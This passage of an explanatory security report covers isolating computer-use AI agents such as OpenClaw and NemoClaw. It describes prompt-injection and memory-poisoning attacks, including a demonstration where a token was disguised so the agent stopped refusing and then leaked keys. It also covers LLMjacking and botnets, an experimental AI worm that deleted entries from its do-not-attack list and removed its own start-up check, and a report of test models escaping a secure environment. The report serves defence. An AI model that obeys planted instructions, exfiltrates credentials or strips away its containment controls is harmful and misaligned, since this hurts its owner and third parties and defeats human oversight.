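All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably Claude obeyed that prompt, not how many employees would fall for the email. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

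The test is relevant to people who run agents on their own computers because the cloud credentials were on the employee's computer for other work. A virtual machine set up for the agent's task wouldn't have needed the credentials file. A network rule would also have blocked the upload unless the employee approved an exception, which someone who has just pasted in the whole task might easily do. Better models don't solve this problem, since a model has to carry out its user's ordinary requests to be useful.

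Colleagues later discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The investigators then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Why some companies resist virtual machines

Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from a company's security software. If the agent ran directly on the host, the software could detect it starting a shell or opening a file of passwords. Anthropic considers this a problem for companies whose compliance rules require them to monitor every machine.

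Anthropic first responded by letting administrators export event logs. These help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but they arrive too late for the security team to stop it. The later option to run monitoring software inside the guest addresses the problem more directly.

Microsoft avoids much of the conflict by treating the agent's virtual machine as a separate computer. The company installs its monitoring software there, gives the machine stricter rules than an ordinary one, and searches its records for warning signs, such as an agent starting an unexpected download tool. This requires the company to control the virtual machine, which it doesn't when a desktop app has a sealed one built in.

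Monitoring the host doesn't catch everything either. Microsoft points out that if a hijacked agent uses the owner's token to download mail, its requests look much like the owner's own automation. A company that avoids virtual machines in order to monitor the agent sees shell and file activity, but may still miss the theft.

### Confirmed harms

The firmest evidence of real attacks concerns skills. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, and Microsoft notes that some were barely disguised malware. United Nations University puts the malicious share of ClawHub's community skills at 12%. Neither figure shows how many people installed one. The share has probably changed, because marketplaces offered more than a million skills by the spring. A malicious skill run without a sandbox had the same access to the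 owner's computer as the agent.

Exposed control pages caused a different kind of harm. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) records more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked API keys, credentials and other sensitive data. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so the number may be inaccurate. OpenClaw's sandbox wouldn't have protected these keys, because they belong to the gateway, which runs outside it. Requiring a login for the control page, or keeping the page off the public internet, would have protected them better.

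SiliconANGLE reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 28,663 exposed addresses it found, about 2%, to earlier breaches. These links don't establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw, because a machine may already have been compromised when its owner installed the agent.

The largest leak came from a misconfigured database, not from anyone's own computer. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* reports that the database, which belonged to a separate project built around these agents, exposed 1.5 million agent API keys and over 35,000 email addresses. Even perfectly isolating an agent would not have protected its key, because the key was in that database.

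These reports establish that keys leaked and malware circulated, but not how many people lost money, files or accounts because an agent on their own machine obeyed a planted message. The demonstrations in earlier sections suggest such cases are quite possible, but a person deciding whether to run OpenClaw in 2026 has no reliable accident rate to consult.

### A laptop, a spare computer and a virtual machine

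The example of the photographer with the Mac shows how the options differ. Her everyday browser is logged in to 20 accounts, and her disk holds client contracts and a key to her cloud storage. She wants OpenClaw to handle her mail, calendar and WhatsApp messages, so she signs it in to those three accounts wherever it runs. OpenClaw's own sandbox is off under every option.

| Question | Everyday laptop | Spare computer | Virtual machine on the laptop |
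|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | The agent's keys and her cloud storage key | The agent's keys | The agent's keys |
| Logged-in sessions | 3, and possibly the other 17 through her everyday browser | 3 | 3 |
| Files | Everything her user account can open | What she copies or synchronises | The guest's disk and any shared folder |
| Outgoing traffic | The internet and her home network | The internet and her home network | The internet, and usually her home network |
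| What survives a restart | Any change to the laptop | Any change, until she wipes the computer | Any change, until she restores a clean snapshot |
| Attacks on others | Messages to her contacts, and traffic from her address | The same | The same |

The spare computer and the virtual machine do equally well on most rows. The virtual machine is easier to restore and costs nothing extra, while the spare computer avoids the risk that the agent breaks out onto her laptop. That risk is small compared with what a hijacked agent can do from inside either one. It can read her mail, write to her clients and use the mailbox to reset passwords on other accounts, as in the example of the events organiser.

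Separate accounts would limit what a hijacked agent can reach far more than a separate machine does. She could share her calendar with an account made for the agent and have it read only the enquiries clients send through her website. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest giving the agent a second phone number, which would keep it out of her private WhatsApp conversations. But her clients would then hear from an unfamiliar number, and the agent couldn't look up what she had agreed with them last year.

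If the agent also has to edit photographs on her Mac, she can keep the gateway in the virtual machine and pair the Mac with it. Pairing puts the laptop back within the agent's reach, unless she sets the Mac to require approval for each command or to allow only certain commands. If the laptop is within reach, the table's first column is the right one to plan for.

### The user's case for accepting the risk

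An owner may understand the risks and still choose to run an agent on the host, because it answers mail and finishes chores every day, while the harm may never happen. By default, OpenClaw ignores messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them, which blocks the easiest way for a stranger to reach the agent. Instructions planted in emails and web pages can still reach it, but the newest models resist most of them.

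Isolation also protects the owner less than its advocates sometimes imply. If the agent needs the mailbox, and the mailbox is the most valuable thing the owner has, a virtual machine protects only the less valuable things. Chavez says current operating systems offer a choice between full access and "sandboxed-to-useless". OpenClaw also appeals to some owners partly because it gives them control. TechSpot points out that it lets them use their own hardware and choose their own model. They would give that up by moving to a vendor's sealed cloud machine.

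Companies make the same calculation. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine because the gains are so large. But Anthropic has engineers who limit the damage and investigate when something fails. Someone running an agent on their own computer normally has no such help, and may not notice for weeks that the agent has been forwarding mail.

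The risk also extends to people other than the owner. The photographer's clients haven't agreed to let an agent read their contracts, and her contacts would receive the phishing messages. An employee who connects a work account exposes the employer to risk. The Dutch data protection authority advised organisations to keep experimental agents such as OpenClaw off systems that handle sensitive or regulated data, according to TechRadar.

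Giving an agent a real mailbox can be sensible for someone who would lose hours of work without it. It is much harder to defend leaving cloud keys, SSH keys and an everyday browser profile within reach of an agent that needs none of them. Moving them out of its reach takes perhaps an afternoon and makes the agent no less useful. Operating systems may eventually make this separation easier. Microsoft's Agent Workspace, which Chavez dates to late 2025, gives an agent its own Windows session and account, with access only to certain files.

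## NVIDIA NemoClaw: changes that outlast the session

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 for people who want to use OpenClaw without running it directly on their own computer. OpenClaw's optional sandbox encloses only the agent's tools, while NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw in a container, including the gateway, the agent's memory and its standing instructions. This protects the host much better than OpenClaw's defaults. However, a hijacked agent can normally change its own memory and instructions, which it reads at the start of every session, so an attacker's changes can keep working after the page that carried the attack is gone.

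### How NemoClaw controls traffic and secrets

OpenShell, one of the sandboxing systems that OpenClaw supports, runs NemoClaw's sandbox and handles its traffic. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* and NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describe roughly these steps:

1. A program in the sandbox tries to connect to a site. OpenShell checks whether the site is on the allowlist and whether this particular program may use it. A rule can let Git contact GitHub, for example, but refuse a general download tool.
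2. For many sites, OpenShell also decrypts the request and checks its type and path, so a rule can allow downloads and block uploads.
3. If the request needs a key that OpenShell holds, OpenShell acts as a credential broker, much like the one in Tracekit Box.
4. If the site isn't on the list, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the user. An approval lasts until the user destroys the sandbox.

The default settings allow access to several package registries. The agent can download from Python's registry but not upload to it. OpenShell doesn't inspect traffic to npm because inspection would break the connection, so the npm upload route from the letting agency example is presumably open here too. Users can choose a "Personal" setting, which lets every program in the sandbox reach almost any address over the usual web ports without approval. OpenShell still blocks the usual addresses of cloud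 metadata endpoints under that setting.

According to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, earlier releases kept the keys for model providers in an unencrypted file on the host. OpenShell now stores them, and the agent sees only placeholders.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents and found that NemoClaw resisted five of 16 attacks, while plain OpenClaw resisted none. NemoClaw stopped attempts to harvest credentials, change the agent's configuration and fetch arbitrary web pages. It didn't stop a malicious skill from writing to the agent's memory, or an attacker in a chat from altering the agent's logs. NVIDIA now says the agent can change its configuration, so the finding about configuration changes may be out of date.

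### Lasso's two demonstrations

The security company Lasso attacked an early test version of NemoClaw. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) describes two demonstrations, neither with a real victim.

In the first, the user asked OpenClaw to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub repository. The repository belonged to the attacker, and its instructions included installing a package. OpenClaw installed it, which automatically ran the attacker's script. The script read a settings file that held the user's OpenClaw credentials and API keys, then posted the contents to the attacker's repository as a proposed code change. It logged in to GitHub with the attacker's token. OpenClaw had refused to run an earlier version because it noticed the token, so Pearl disguised the token. OpenClaw recognised the new version as malicious only after the script had sent the keys.

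The second demonstration started with a malicious npm package. Its installation script tested which programs could reach which sites and found that Node, the program that runs JavaScript, could contact the chat service Discord, then sent recent lines of the shell history there. It also created a scheduled job in OpenClaw that ran the script again every few minutes, so deleting the package would not have stopped it. Finally, it added an instruction to SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's personality and style, and OpenClaw gave no warning.

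In both cases, OpenShell enforced its rules correctly. But a rule that lets Node reach a site also lets any JavaScript program running in Node reach it, including the attacker's. The model's caution was also of limited use, because once OpenClaw had agreed to install the package, the script carried out the rest of the attack.

An attacker could use the same access to change the agent's skills and memories, or make it favour the attacker's packages in later projects. Pearl also warns that an attacker could spread malicious code to other people by tampering with the user's repositories. That is plausible for an agent allowed to upload code, but Lasso didn't demonstrate it.

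The attacks did not reach the host. Pearl told bdtechtalks (*How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*) that without the sandbox, the first attack would have compromised the whole computer, including SSH keys and browser cookies.

Pearl first had to make four changes to the set-up, including installing GitHub's command-line program and letting Node use Discord. Three of them worked around known gaps that NVIDIA later closed, so they don't seriously weaken the result.

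### NVIDIA's response

NVIDIA told Lasso that the attacks were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the effects of prompt injection. OpenShell did protect the host, but the user still lost API keys, which may have been the most valuable things in the sandbox.

The current version would make both demonstrations harder. NVIDIA no longer includes GitHub in the basic allowlist, and users have to turn on Discord themselves. An attacker who copied the settings file should now find placeholders instead of the model keys. None of this protects SOUL.md, because changing a file inside the sandbox doesn't require a network connection.

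### One injection over three sessions

OpenClaw keeps most of its lasting instructions in text files. Besides SOUL.md, they include a file of working rules, a profile of the user and a long-term memory file. Skills and scheduled jobs also persist across sessions.

Suppose a translator runs OpenClaw in NemoClaw and has connected her mailbox.

- On Monday she asks the agent to summarise a style guide that arrived by email. The guide contains planted text, and the agent saves a false preference in its memory: she wants a copy of every finished translation sent to a certain "review" address. It also creates a weekly job to check that this preference is still there.
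- On Wednesday, in a new session, she asks the agent to send a confidential contract to a client. The agent reads its memory and copies in the attacker. The style guide isn't open, and her request is perfectly ordinary. She notices the extra address afterwards, so she deletes the email and the false preference.
- The following Monday the scheduled job starts a session on its own. It finds the preference missing and writes it back.

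*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two steps by planting false memories about the user through documents that an assistant read. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them in only 15 of the 200 tests that aimed to influence an agent's later actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases.

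Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac with working Gmail and Stripe accounts. In one session they planted a false memory, and in another they made a request that could trigger harm, such as an unauthorised refund. Depending on the model, the agent took the harmful action in 10% to 37% of cases without the false memory and in 44% to 89% with it. The researchers planted the memories through their own prompts, so these figures are better evidence of what a false memory does than of how easily a stranger can create one. Newer models may also do better.

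### What each reset removes

The translator's clean-up failed because she removed only one of the two changes. NemoClaw offers three broader resets. The table is based on NVIDIA's *Understand Sandbox State* and security guidance. The entry for scheduled jobs follows from where NemoClaw stores them.

| | Restart | Rebuild with saved state | Destroy and start clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions and memory | Remain | Remain | Removed |
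| Malicious skills and scheduled jobs | Remain | Remain | Removed |
| Tools installed in the agent's home folder | Remain | Remain | Removed |
| Sites approved during the hijack | Remain allowed | Remain allowed | Blocked again |
| What the user loses | Work in progress | Work in progress and temporary files | The agent's memory, skills, settings and any files not copied out |

A restart can fix a crash, but it does very little against a hijack because a scheduled job can start the programs it stopped again.

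NVIDIA designed the rebuild for upgrades, where users want to keep everything, so it is less thorough than it sounds. According to NVIDIA's *How do I upgrade an AI coding agent's sandbox* (2026), NemoClaw backs up the agent's files, removes credentials from the backup, destroys the old sandbox, creates a new one and restores the files. This would also restore the false preference and the weekly job. A rebuild might have broken Lasso's scheduled job, because the job's script was in a temporary folder, but an attacker could avoid that by saving the script in the home folder.

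After a suspected hijack, NVIDIA advises users to recreate the sandbox from trusted inputs. This is the only one of the three resets that removes all the changes in the table. Someone who has spent months teaching an agent her clients' preferences would lose much of that work.

NVIDIA's *Backup and Restore Workspace Files* recommends making a backup before destroying a sandbox. This is sensible in ordinary maintenance, but restoring any backup or snapshot taken after a hijack brings back the attacker's changes, possibly including custom network rules. A snapshot from before the injection is much better. If the translator has one from the Sunday before the email arrived, she loses only what the agent has learned since then. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) also proposes returning to earlier checkpoints.

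She may struggle to tell when the injection happened, since a false memory can lie unused for weeks and a hijacked agent may have altered its own logs. If she can't, she can keep the latest backup outside the new sandbox and read through it. The instruction and memory files are plain text, so she can copy across only the lines she recognises. She should reinstall skills from their original source, because few users can check a program by reading it.

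A clean sandbox doesn't cancel stolen keys or recall the contract, and it may still be connected to something the attacker has changed on the host. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company Oasis in which a visit to a malicious website gave an attacker control of Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own computer. The attacker could add a hidden instruction to everything the model read. The instruction remained in new chats, and would presumably remain in a new sandbox that used the same model. An outside expert quoted in the article says NemoClaw's current design refuses the exposed Ollama set-up in the configurations it covers.

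### Read-only instruction files

NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, a preview of the documentation from August 2026, describes an optional lock that the user applies from the host. The lock makes the agent's instructions, memory, skills and scheduled jobs read-only. It also breaks hard links, so the agent can't change a locked file through a second name. As designed, the lock should have blocked the change to SOUL.md and the scheduled job in Lasso's demonstration, but NVIDIA publishes no test of the lock against an attack.

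NVIDIA recommends the lock for agents that are always on and handle sensitive work. The files must be clean when they are locked, because locking a poisoned file keeps the malicious content in place. The drawback is that the agent can no longer remember anything new. Pearl points out that users like telling an agent to change its own instructions, and that doing this from outside makes the work slower and clumsier.

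For the translator, it would be better to lock the instructions, skills and scheduled jobs but leave the memory writable, because the first three should rarely change, while the memory may change every day. This setup would have prevented the weekly job but not the false preference.

### Reviewed memory writes

Wang and colleagues tested a softer protection that told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or instructions. Successful injections fell from 87% to 5%, but legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6% on average, so the models were holding back nearly everything. The experiment doesn't show how well an owner would have sorted good updates from bad ones. Given how readily Claude Code users approved requests, a daily list of harmless-looking preferences would probably get little attention.

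Poisoned memories are hard to filter automatically. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that a poisoned memory can look exactly like a legitimate fact or preference, with no command for a filter to find. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made before an agent saves a memory were much less effective against attacks subtler than a single false entry, such as a memory that has no effect until a particular situation arises.

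NemoClaw scans what the agent writes to its memory and instruction files, but only for secrets such as API keys. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) lists the scanner's 14 patterns, and none of them would match the translator's false preference. The scanner also checks only writes made with the agent's own editing tools, so a script like Lasso's could write to the files directly without being scanned.

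*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends recording where each memory came from, so that the agent can give less weight to untrusted sources. This seems the most promising approach, because it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious wording. For example, the agent should never have treated a preference as the translator's when it came from somebody else's email attachment. The record has to be outside the agent's control, or an attacker could forge it.

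### Checks at start-up

In May 2026, Anthropic described poisoned memory as a growing threat because more of what an agent reads now carries over between sessions, including project instructions, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. It expects that good classifiers for scanning this material at the start of a session will need to become more common, but it gave no figures on how well they work. Such classifiers would face the same problem as filters on memory writes, although they would get another chance to catch a bad entry each time the agent started.

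A simpler check compares a file with a fingerprint taken when it was clean. NemoClaw can do this for OpenClaw's main settings file and refuse to start if the file has changed. But by default the agent can alter the fingerprint too, so NemoClaw doesn't enforce the check unless the user has locked the fingerprint. Fingerprints would also work for SOUL.md, but not for a memory file that is supposed to change.

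There is better evidence for checks before each action. At the start of each session, Wang and colleagues loaded a safety checklist that made the agent confirm what the user intended and whether the action was reversible. On the most vulnerable model, this cut the success rate of attacks through false memories from 89% to 18%. Attacks through malicious skills still succeeded 64% of the time, because a skill's program can act without the model considering the checklist.

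Pearl would put the main check on outgoing traffic because a user can restore a changed file but can't get leaked data back. The system would block transfers of data from credential files to unfamiliar servers, and a second model would compare doubtful transfers with the user's request. This might have stopped the translator's contract from reaching the "review" address, since she had asked the agent to send it only to her client. Lasso sells this general kind of security, and the article gives no test results for the proposal.

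## Agent machines used to attack others

With NemoClaw's "Personal" setting, any program in the translator's sandbox can contact almost any website. The container still protects her computer, but it doesn't protect the people a hijacked agent could attack from inside it. The agent could use the machine's processing power, its internet address and the model account she pays for. In an office, the machine might also be on the company's internal network, where computers often accept connections from one another with few checks.

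An attacker who wants to use an agent's machine to flood a website with traffic doesn't need the machine owner's files or passwords, so keeping those out of the sandbox doesn't protect the website. The owner may lose nothing and have no reason to check the machine.

Attackers could use a hijacked agent's machine in four ways. They could install ordinary malware that makes it part of a botnet, a group of compromised machines under one attacker's control. They could send the agent instructions without installing anything. They could mine cryptocurrency on the machine, or sell its computing power and model access. Or they could use the machine to break into others on the same network.

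As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a botnet of hijacked computer-use agents. The confirmed attacks involved other AI servers and accounts, or people misusing their own agents. The table leaves out the misused agents, which are discussed below.

| Use | Hijacked computer-use agents | Other AI servers and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet malware | One company's claim, on weak evidence | Real attacks on Langflow and Ray servers |
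| Steering by messages | Researchers' demonstrations | No confirmed case |
| Mining or resale | No confirmed case | Real attacks, some costing over $100,000 a day |
| Reaching other machines | No confirmed case | Real attacks on groups of Ray servers |

### Botnet malware on AI servers

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications and agents. Its servers run code that developers submit, and a flaw let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in. In June 2025, Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to install Flodrix, malware that uses infected servers to flood other systems with traffic. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned of the same attacks in *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow*.

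Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in March 2025, but many users evidently didn't install the update. Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, found attackers still using the flaw 16 months later. They installed a version of Gafgyt, an old family of botnet malware, that only flooded networks. It didn't mine cryptocurrency, look for neighbouring machines or keep itself running after a restart. Cashdollar thinks AI servers attract such attackers because they have fast connections and company networks often let their outgoing traffic through with little checking.

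*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign against Ray, software that spreads AI workloads across a group of servers. The attackers submitted jobs to Ray servers that accepted them from anyone on the internet, then used Ray's own scheduling to run their program on every server in the group. They mined cryptocurrency, searched for cloud credentials and opened remote command lines, one of which stayed open for 22 hours. They also kept processor use to about 60% so that the owners were less likely to notice.

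Ray's developers don't consider this a flaw, because they intend Ray only for closed networks. But more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet in November 2025, including some decoys set up by researchers. OpenClaw's maintainers take a similar view of their defaults, and many OpenClaw users also ignored the warnings.

None of these servers was a computer-use agent. But the attackers needed only a machine that would run their code and connect to the internet, and many agent sandboxes do both.

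### The claimed OpenClaw botnet

DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* comes closest to reporting an agent botnet. DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, found OpenClaw servers through internet scans and looked for their addresses among the visitors to its customers' websites. Much of the traffic from these servers was copying prices and product listings. Some consisted of attempts at account takeover or payment fraud, and about half of all requests were scanning for vulnerabilities. DataDome concluded that criminals had hijacked the servers and were building a botnet.

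DataDome's evidence is equally consistent with criminals renting cheap servers and installing OpenClaw themselves to copy prices, with no hijacking involved. DataDome notes that most of the servers were at budget cloud providers, and that low cost attracts attackers who want disposable machines. It doesn't describe a command channel connecting the servers, or explain how it distinguished hijacked servers from ones the attackers had set up themselves.

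There is better evidence that attackers broke into some OpenClaw machines. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports that several groups began exploiting OpenClaw within 72 hours of its rise in popularity. They used software flaws, exposed control pages and stolen credentials, among other methods. An attacker who gets in that way controls the machine without having to manipulate the model. Nobody has shown one attacker directing many of these machines against other people.

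Researchers consider it possible to use hijacked agents to attack others, but the two sources cited here describe a risk rather than an actual attack. *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?*, a Texas A&M post by guofei (2026), presents a study of 470 security advisories about OpenClaw and warns that criminals could build botnets from its agents. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports a research finding that attackers could build a botnet by exploiting models' hallucinations on nine AI platforms.

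### Steering the agent by messages

An attacker who can keep reaching the agent with planted text may not need malware. The agent could check a web page or an inbox for new instructions and carry them out with its ordinary tools. Security software would find no malicious program, and the traffic would look much like the agent's normal work. In Zenity's demonstration, the agent in ChatGPT Atlas sent phishing messages in this way to all of the victim's WhatsApp contacts, from an account they knew.

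Steering a hijacked agent through messages is a poor method for most attacks on strangers. Every step needs a call to a model, which takes seconds and costs money, and the model may refuse. A simple program can send thousands of requests in that time with no risk of refusal. Messages are more useful when the task needs some judgement, such as writing a convincing reply to a customer. An attacker who only wants a botnet would do better to hijack the agent once and have it install ordinary malware, much as Rehberger did in his 2024 demonstration.

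People have also directed their own agents against others. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a man who told Google's command-line agent that he was an authorised security tester, and the agent accepted this. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that one operator used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. These were real attacks, but nobody had hijacked the agents. A sandbox that the user controls offers no protection here, because the user is the attacker. Only the model's developer, the cloud provider or the target can step in.

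### Mining and stolen model access

An agent's machine is usually a poor place to mine cryptocurrency. Some of the programs used against Ray looked for machines with at least four processors, and later eight. The attackers particularly wanted NVIDIA's A100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, which a typical agent sandbox doesn't have. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so stealing one for a day yields less than $100 worth of computing.

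The model account can be worth far more. LLMjacking is the theft of access to an AI model that somebody else pays for. Google's security researchers investigated such thefts at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia Pacific region. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day.

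Thieves often resell this access. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes an unlimited plan for about $60 a month that Google believes runs on stolen keys. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that found unprotected AI services, tested them and resold access. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about two months, but because these sessions were on decoys, they are little help in estimating the number of victims. Business Standard (2026) reports that attackers also generate AI activity just to run up the victim's bill, which the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting.

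Attackers can also use stolen access to launch further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an autonomous hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys. Symantec found attackers using their own agent to take over exposed AI models, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Its makers meant it to run a whole attack without human help (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The owner of a stolen key may therefore pay for an attack on someone else, and the model provider's records would presumably point to the owner first.

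These were thefts from companies' cloud and model accounts, and none is confirmed to have involved a key taken from a hijacked computer-use agent. But a key copied from an agent's container would work just as well. A credential broker prevents the copying, but a hijacked machine can still pass strangers' requests through the broker while the session lasts, so the account still needs a spending limit.

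### A weekend with a stolen key

A small design studio, for example, might run its agent in a container that holds the studio's model key. If a thief copies the key at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. At the reported figure of $100,000 a day, assuming a constant hourly rate, that comes to $262,500.

| What limits the theft | How long the thief can use the key | Largest bill |
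|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 hours | $262,500 |
| An alert, and someone who revokes the key after three hours | 3 hours | $12,500 |
| A cap of $200 per calendar day | 63 hours, over four calendar days | $800 |

The figure of $100,000 a day comes from some of the worst cases, and a small customer's account may not allow that much use. But charges can also build up faster. MSSP Alert, reporting research by the security company Sysdig, mentions a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours, more than twice that rate. David reports that some victims' losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, which would take ten days at $100,000 a day.

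The daily cap works best here because it takes effect without anyone monitoring the account. The provider has to enforce it, since a thief who has copied the key never uses the studio's machine again. The thief can still use up the day's allowance and leave the studio's agent unable to work, but for most small firms that is much better than a six-figure bill.

The thief earns far less than the studio loses. A reseller charging $60 a month would need 4,375 subscribers to take in $262,500 a month.

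### A worm that plans its own attacks

A machine's place on an internal network can be more useful to an attacker than its processor or model account. Many firewalls inspect traffic from the internet closely but barely check traffic between office computers. Attackers have spread through Ray clusters, and SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* reports that the attackers in that campaign aimed to move from AI servers to internal systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of a secure environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though no outsider had hijacked them (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

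The most detailed evidence on movement inside a network comes from an experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers built a prototype worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right updates stops them. This one used a language model to choose an attack for each machine it found. The experiment ran on a closed network and didn't start from a hijacked agent.

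The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated Linux servers, Windows servers and small connected devices such as cameras. The researchers gave each machine at least one known kind of weakness. They used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU, without retraining it. They started the worm on one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated this 15 times.

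On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote, but other copies of the worm made up for this by retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm also broke into machines through weaknesses made public after the model's training ended, using published information that the researchers supplied.

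The network was an easy target because every machine had a weakness and could contact every other, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, long enough for a company with decent monitoring to respond. But the researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and newer models would probably write better attack code.

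Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could spread at no extra cost to the attacker, because it would run its model on stolen GPUs. In their main experiment, however, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it set up its own model and started a copy of itself there in 22 of 32 attempts. They therefore showed that the worm could spread and that it could run its own model, but they did not demonstrate a worm spreading with only stolen GPUs.

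Agent machines could make that easier, because a worm that found a paid model key could use the account instead of a GPU. The researchers deliberately left this out, but they warn that a future worm could use stolen keys if model providers' controls are imperfect, and they cite a past OpenClaw flaw that let attackers steal such keys. The model's provider could then stop the worm by revoking the keys, which isn't possible with a model running on stolen hardware.

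### Why the researchers put the rules outside

Guan and colleagues had to let the worm attack its neighbours without letting it reach anyone else. They put their controls on the host and its supporting servers, where the worm had no rights, and used four layers:

1. A firewall on the host blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule specifically allowed it. Security engineers call this default-deny.
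2. A proxy imitated the internet by supplying saved copies of software packages, so the worm could install what it needed without a real connection.
3. Further rules stopped the lab's own servers from connecting to the internet, which closed indirect routes such as DNS lookups.
4. The worm had to get permission from a service on the host before it started, so that nobody could launch it on an ordinary laptop by accident.

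Rules inside a virtual machine couldn't do this job, because a program with administrator rights there can change or delete them. The worm did this several times without being instructed to. Its code included a list of addresses it must not attack, and it sometimes removed an address from the list before targeting it. When a start-up check wrongly stopped some copies from running, the worm removed the check. The firewall on the host still blocked its traffic, and the researchers report no breach of containment.

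The researchers also couldn't rely on the worm's logs, so they inspected each machine from outside to confirm the results. In one run, someone had accidentally packed the test network's passwords in with the worm, which found them and spread quickly. The researchers then stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and it spread through the network again. They left this run out of their results.

Commercial sandboxes sometimes run their controls inside the guest. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Cowork's check on requests to the company's own service runs inside the guest.

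### How well the usual limits protect other people

Egress limits are most effective against botnets. A default-deny rule would have cut the Gafgyt malware off from its operator, who used an unusual port, and stopped its floods. An allowlist would have been less effective against the Ray attackers' downloads, because they kept their programs on GitLab and GitHub, which many companies approve. It would still have blocked the connection to their mining service, even though they had disguised that connection as ordinary web traffic.

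An agent that has to browse freely can't use a short allowlist. Its owner can still allow only web traffic and limit the volume of that traffic and the number of sites the agent contacts per minute. These limits would hardly slow an agent that reads pages at about human speed, but they would make a flood or a large scan nearly useless. They wouldn't stop the agent from sending a few hundred phishing messages from a real mailbox.

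Blocking access to private networks is easier and probably worth doing by default. Most agents need the web but don't need to reach the office printer or a colleague's computer. Tracekit Box and Cowork's cloud sandbox already block such connections. An agent that needs one internal system can have an exception for that address. Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing company networks into small segments, so that one compromised machine can reach only a few others. This also protects against other kinds of intruders, but it takes far more work than adding one rule to a sandbox.

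Destroying the sandbox after each task gives only limited protection. It would have removed the Gafgyt malware, which couldn't survive a restart. But the Ray attackers set infected servers to download their program again every 15 minutes, so an image saved from one of those servers could have carried the infection into the next machine. Replacing one machine also does little against a worm if infected neighbours can attack the replacement, and it doesn't cancel a stolen model key or cloud role credential.

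Cloud providers can spot some attacks that the owner misses, such as a machine suddenly scanning thousands of addresses, and can disconnect the machine even if they can't reach the owner. They have more trouble with slow or ordinary-looking activity. MSSP Alert points out that use of stolen model access is harder to detect than cryptocurrency mining, which causes a jump in processor use. Model providers can look for sudden changes in an account's spending or the kind of requests it makes, but a busy agent's normal use may also vary a great deal.

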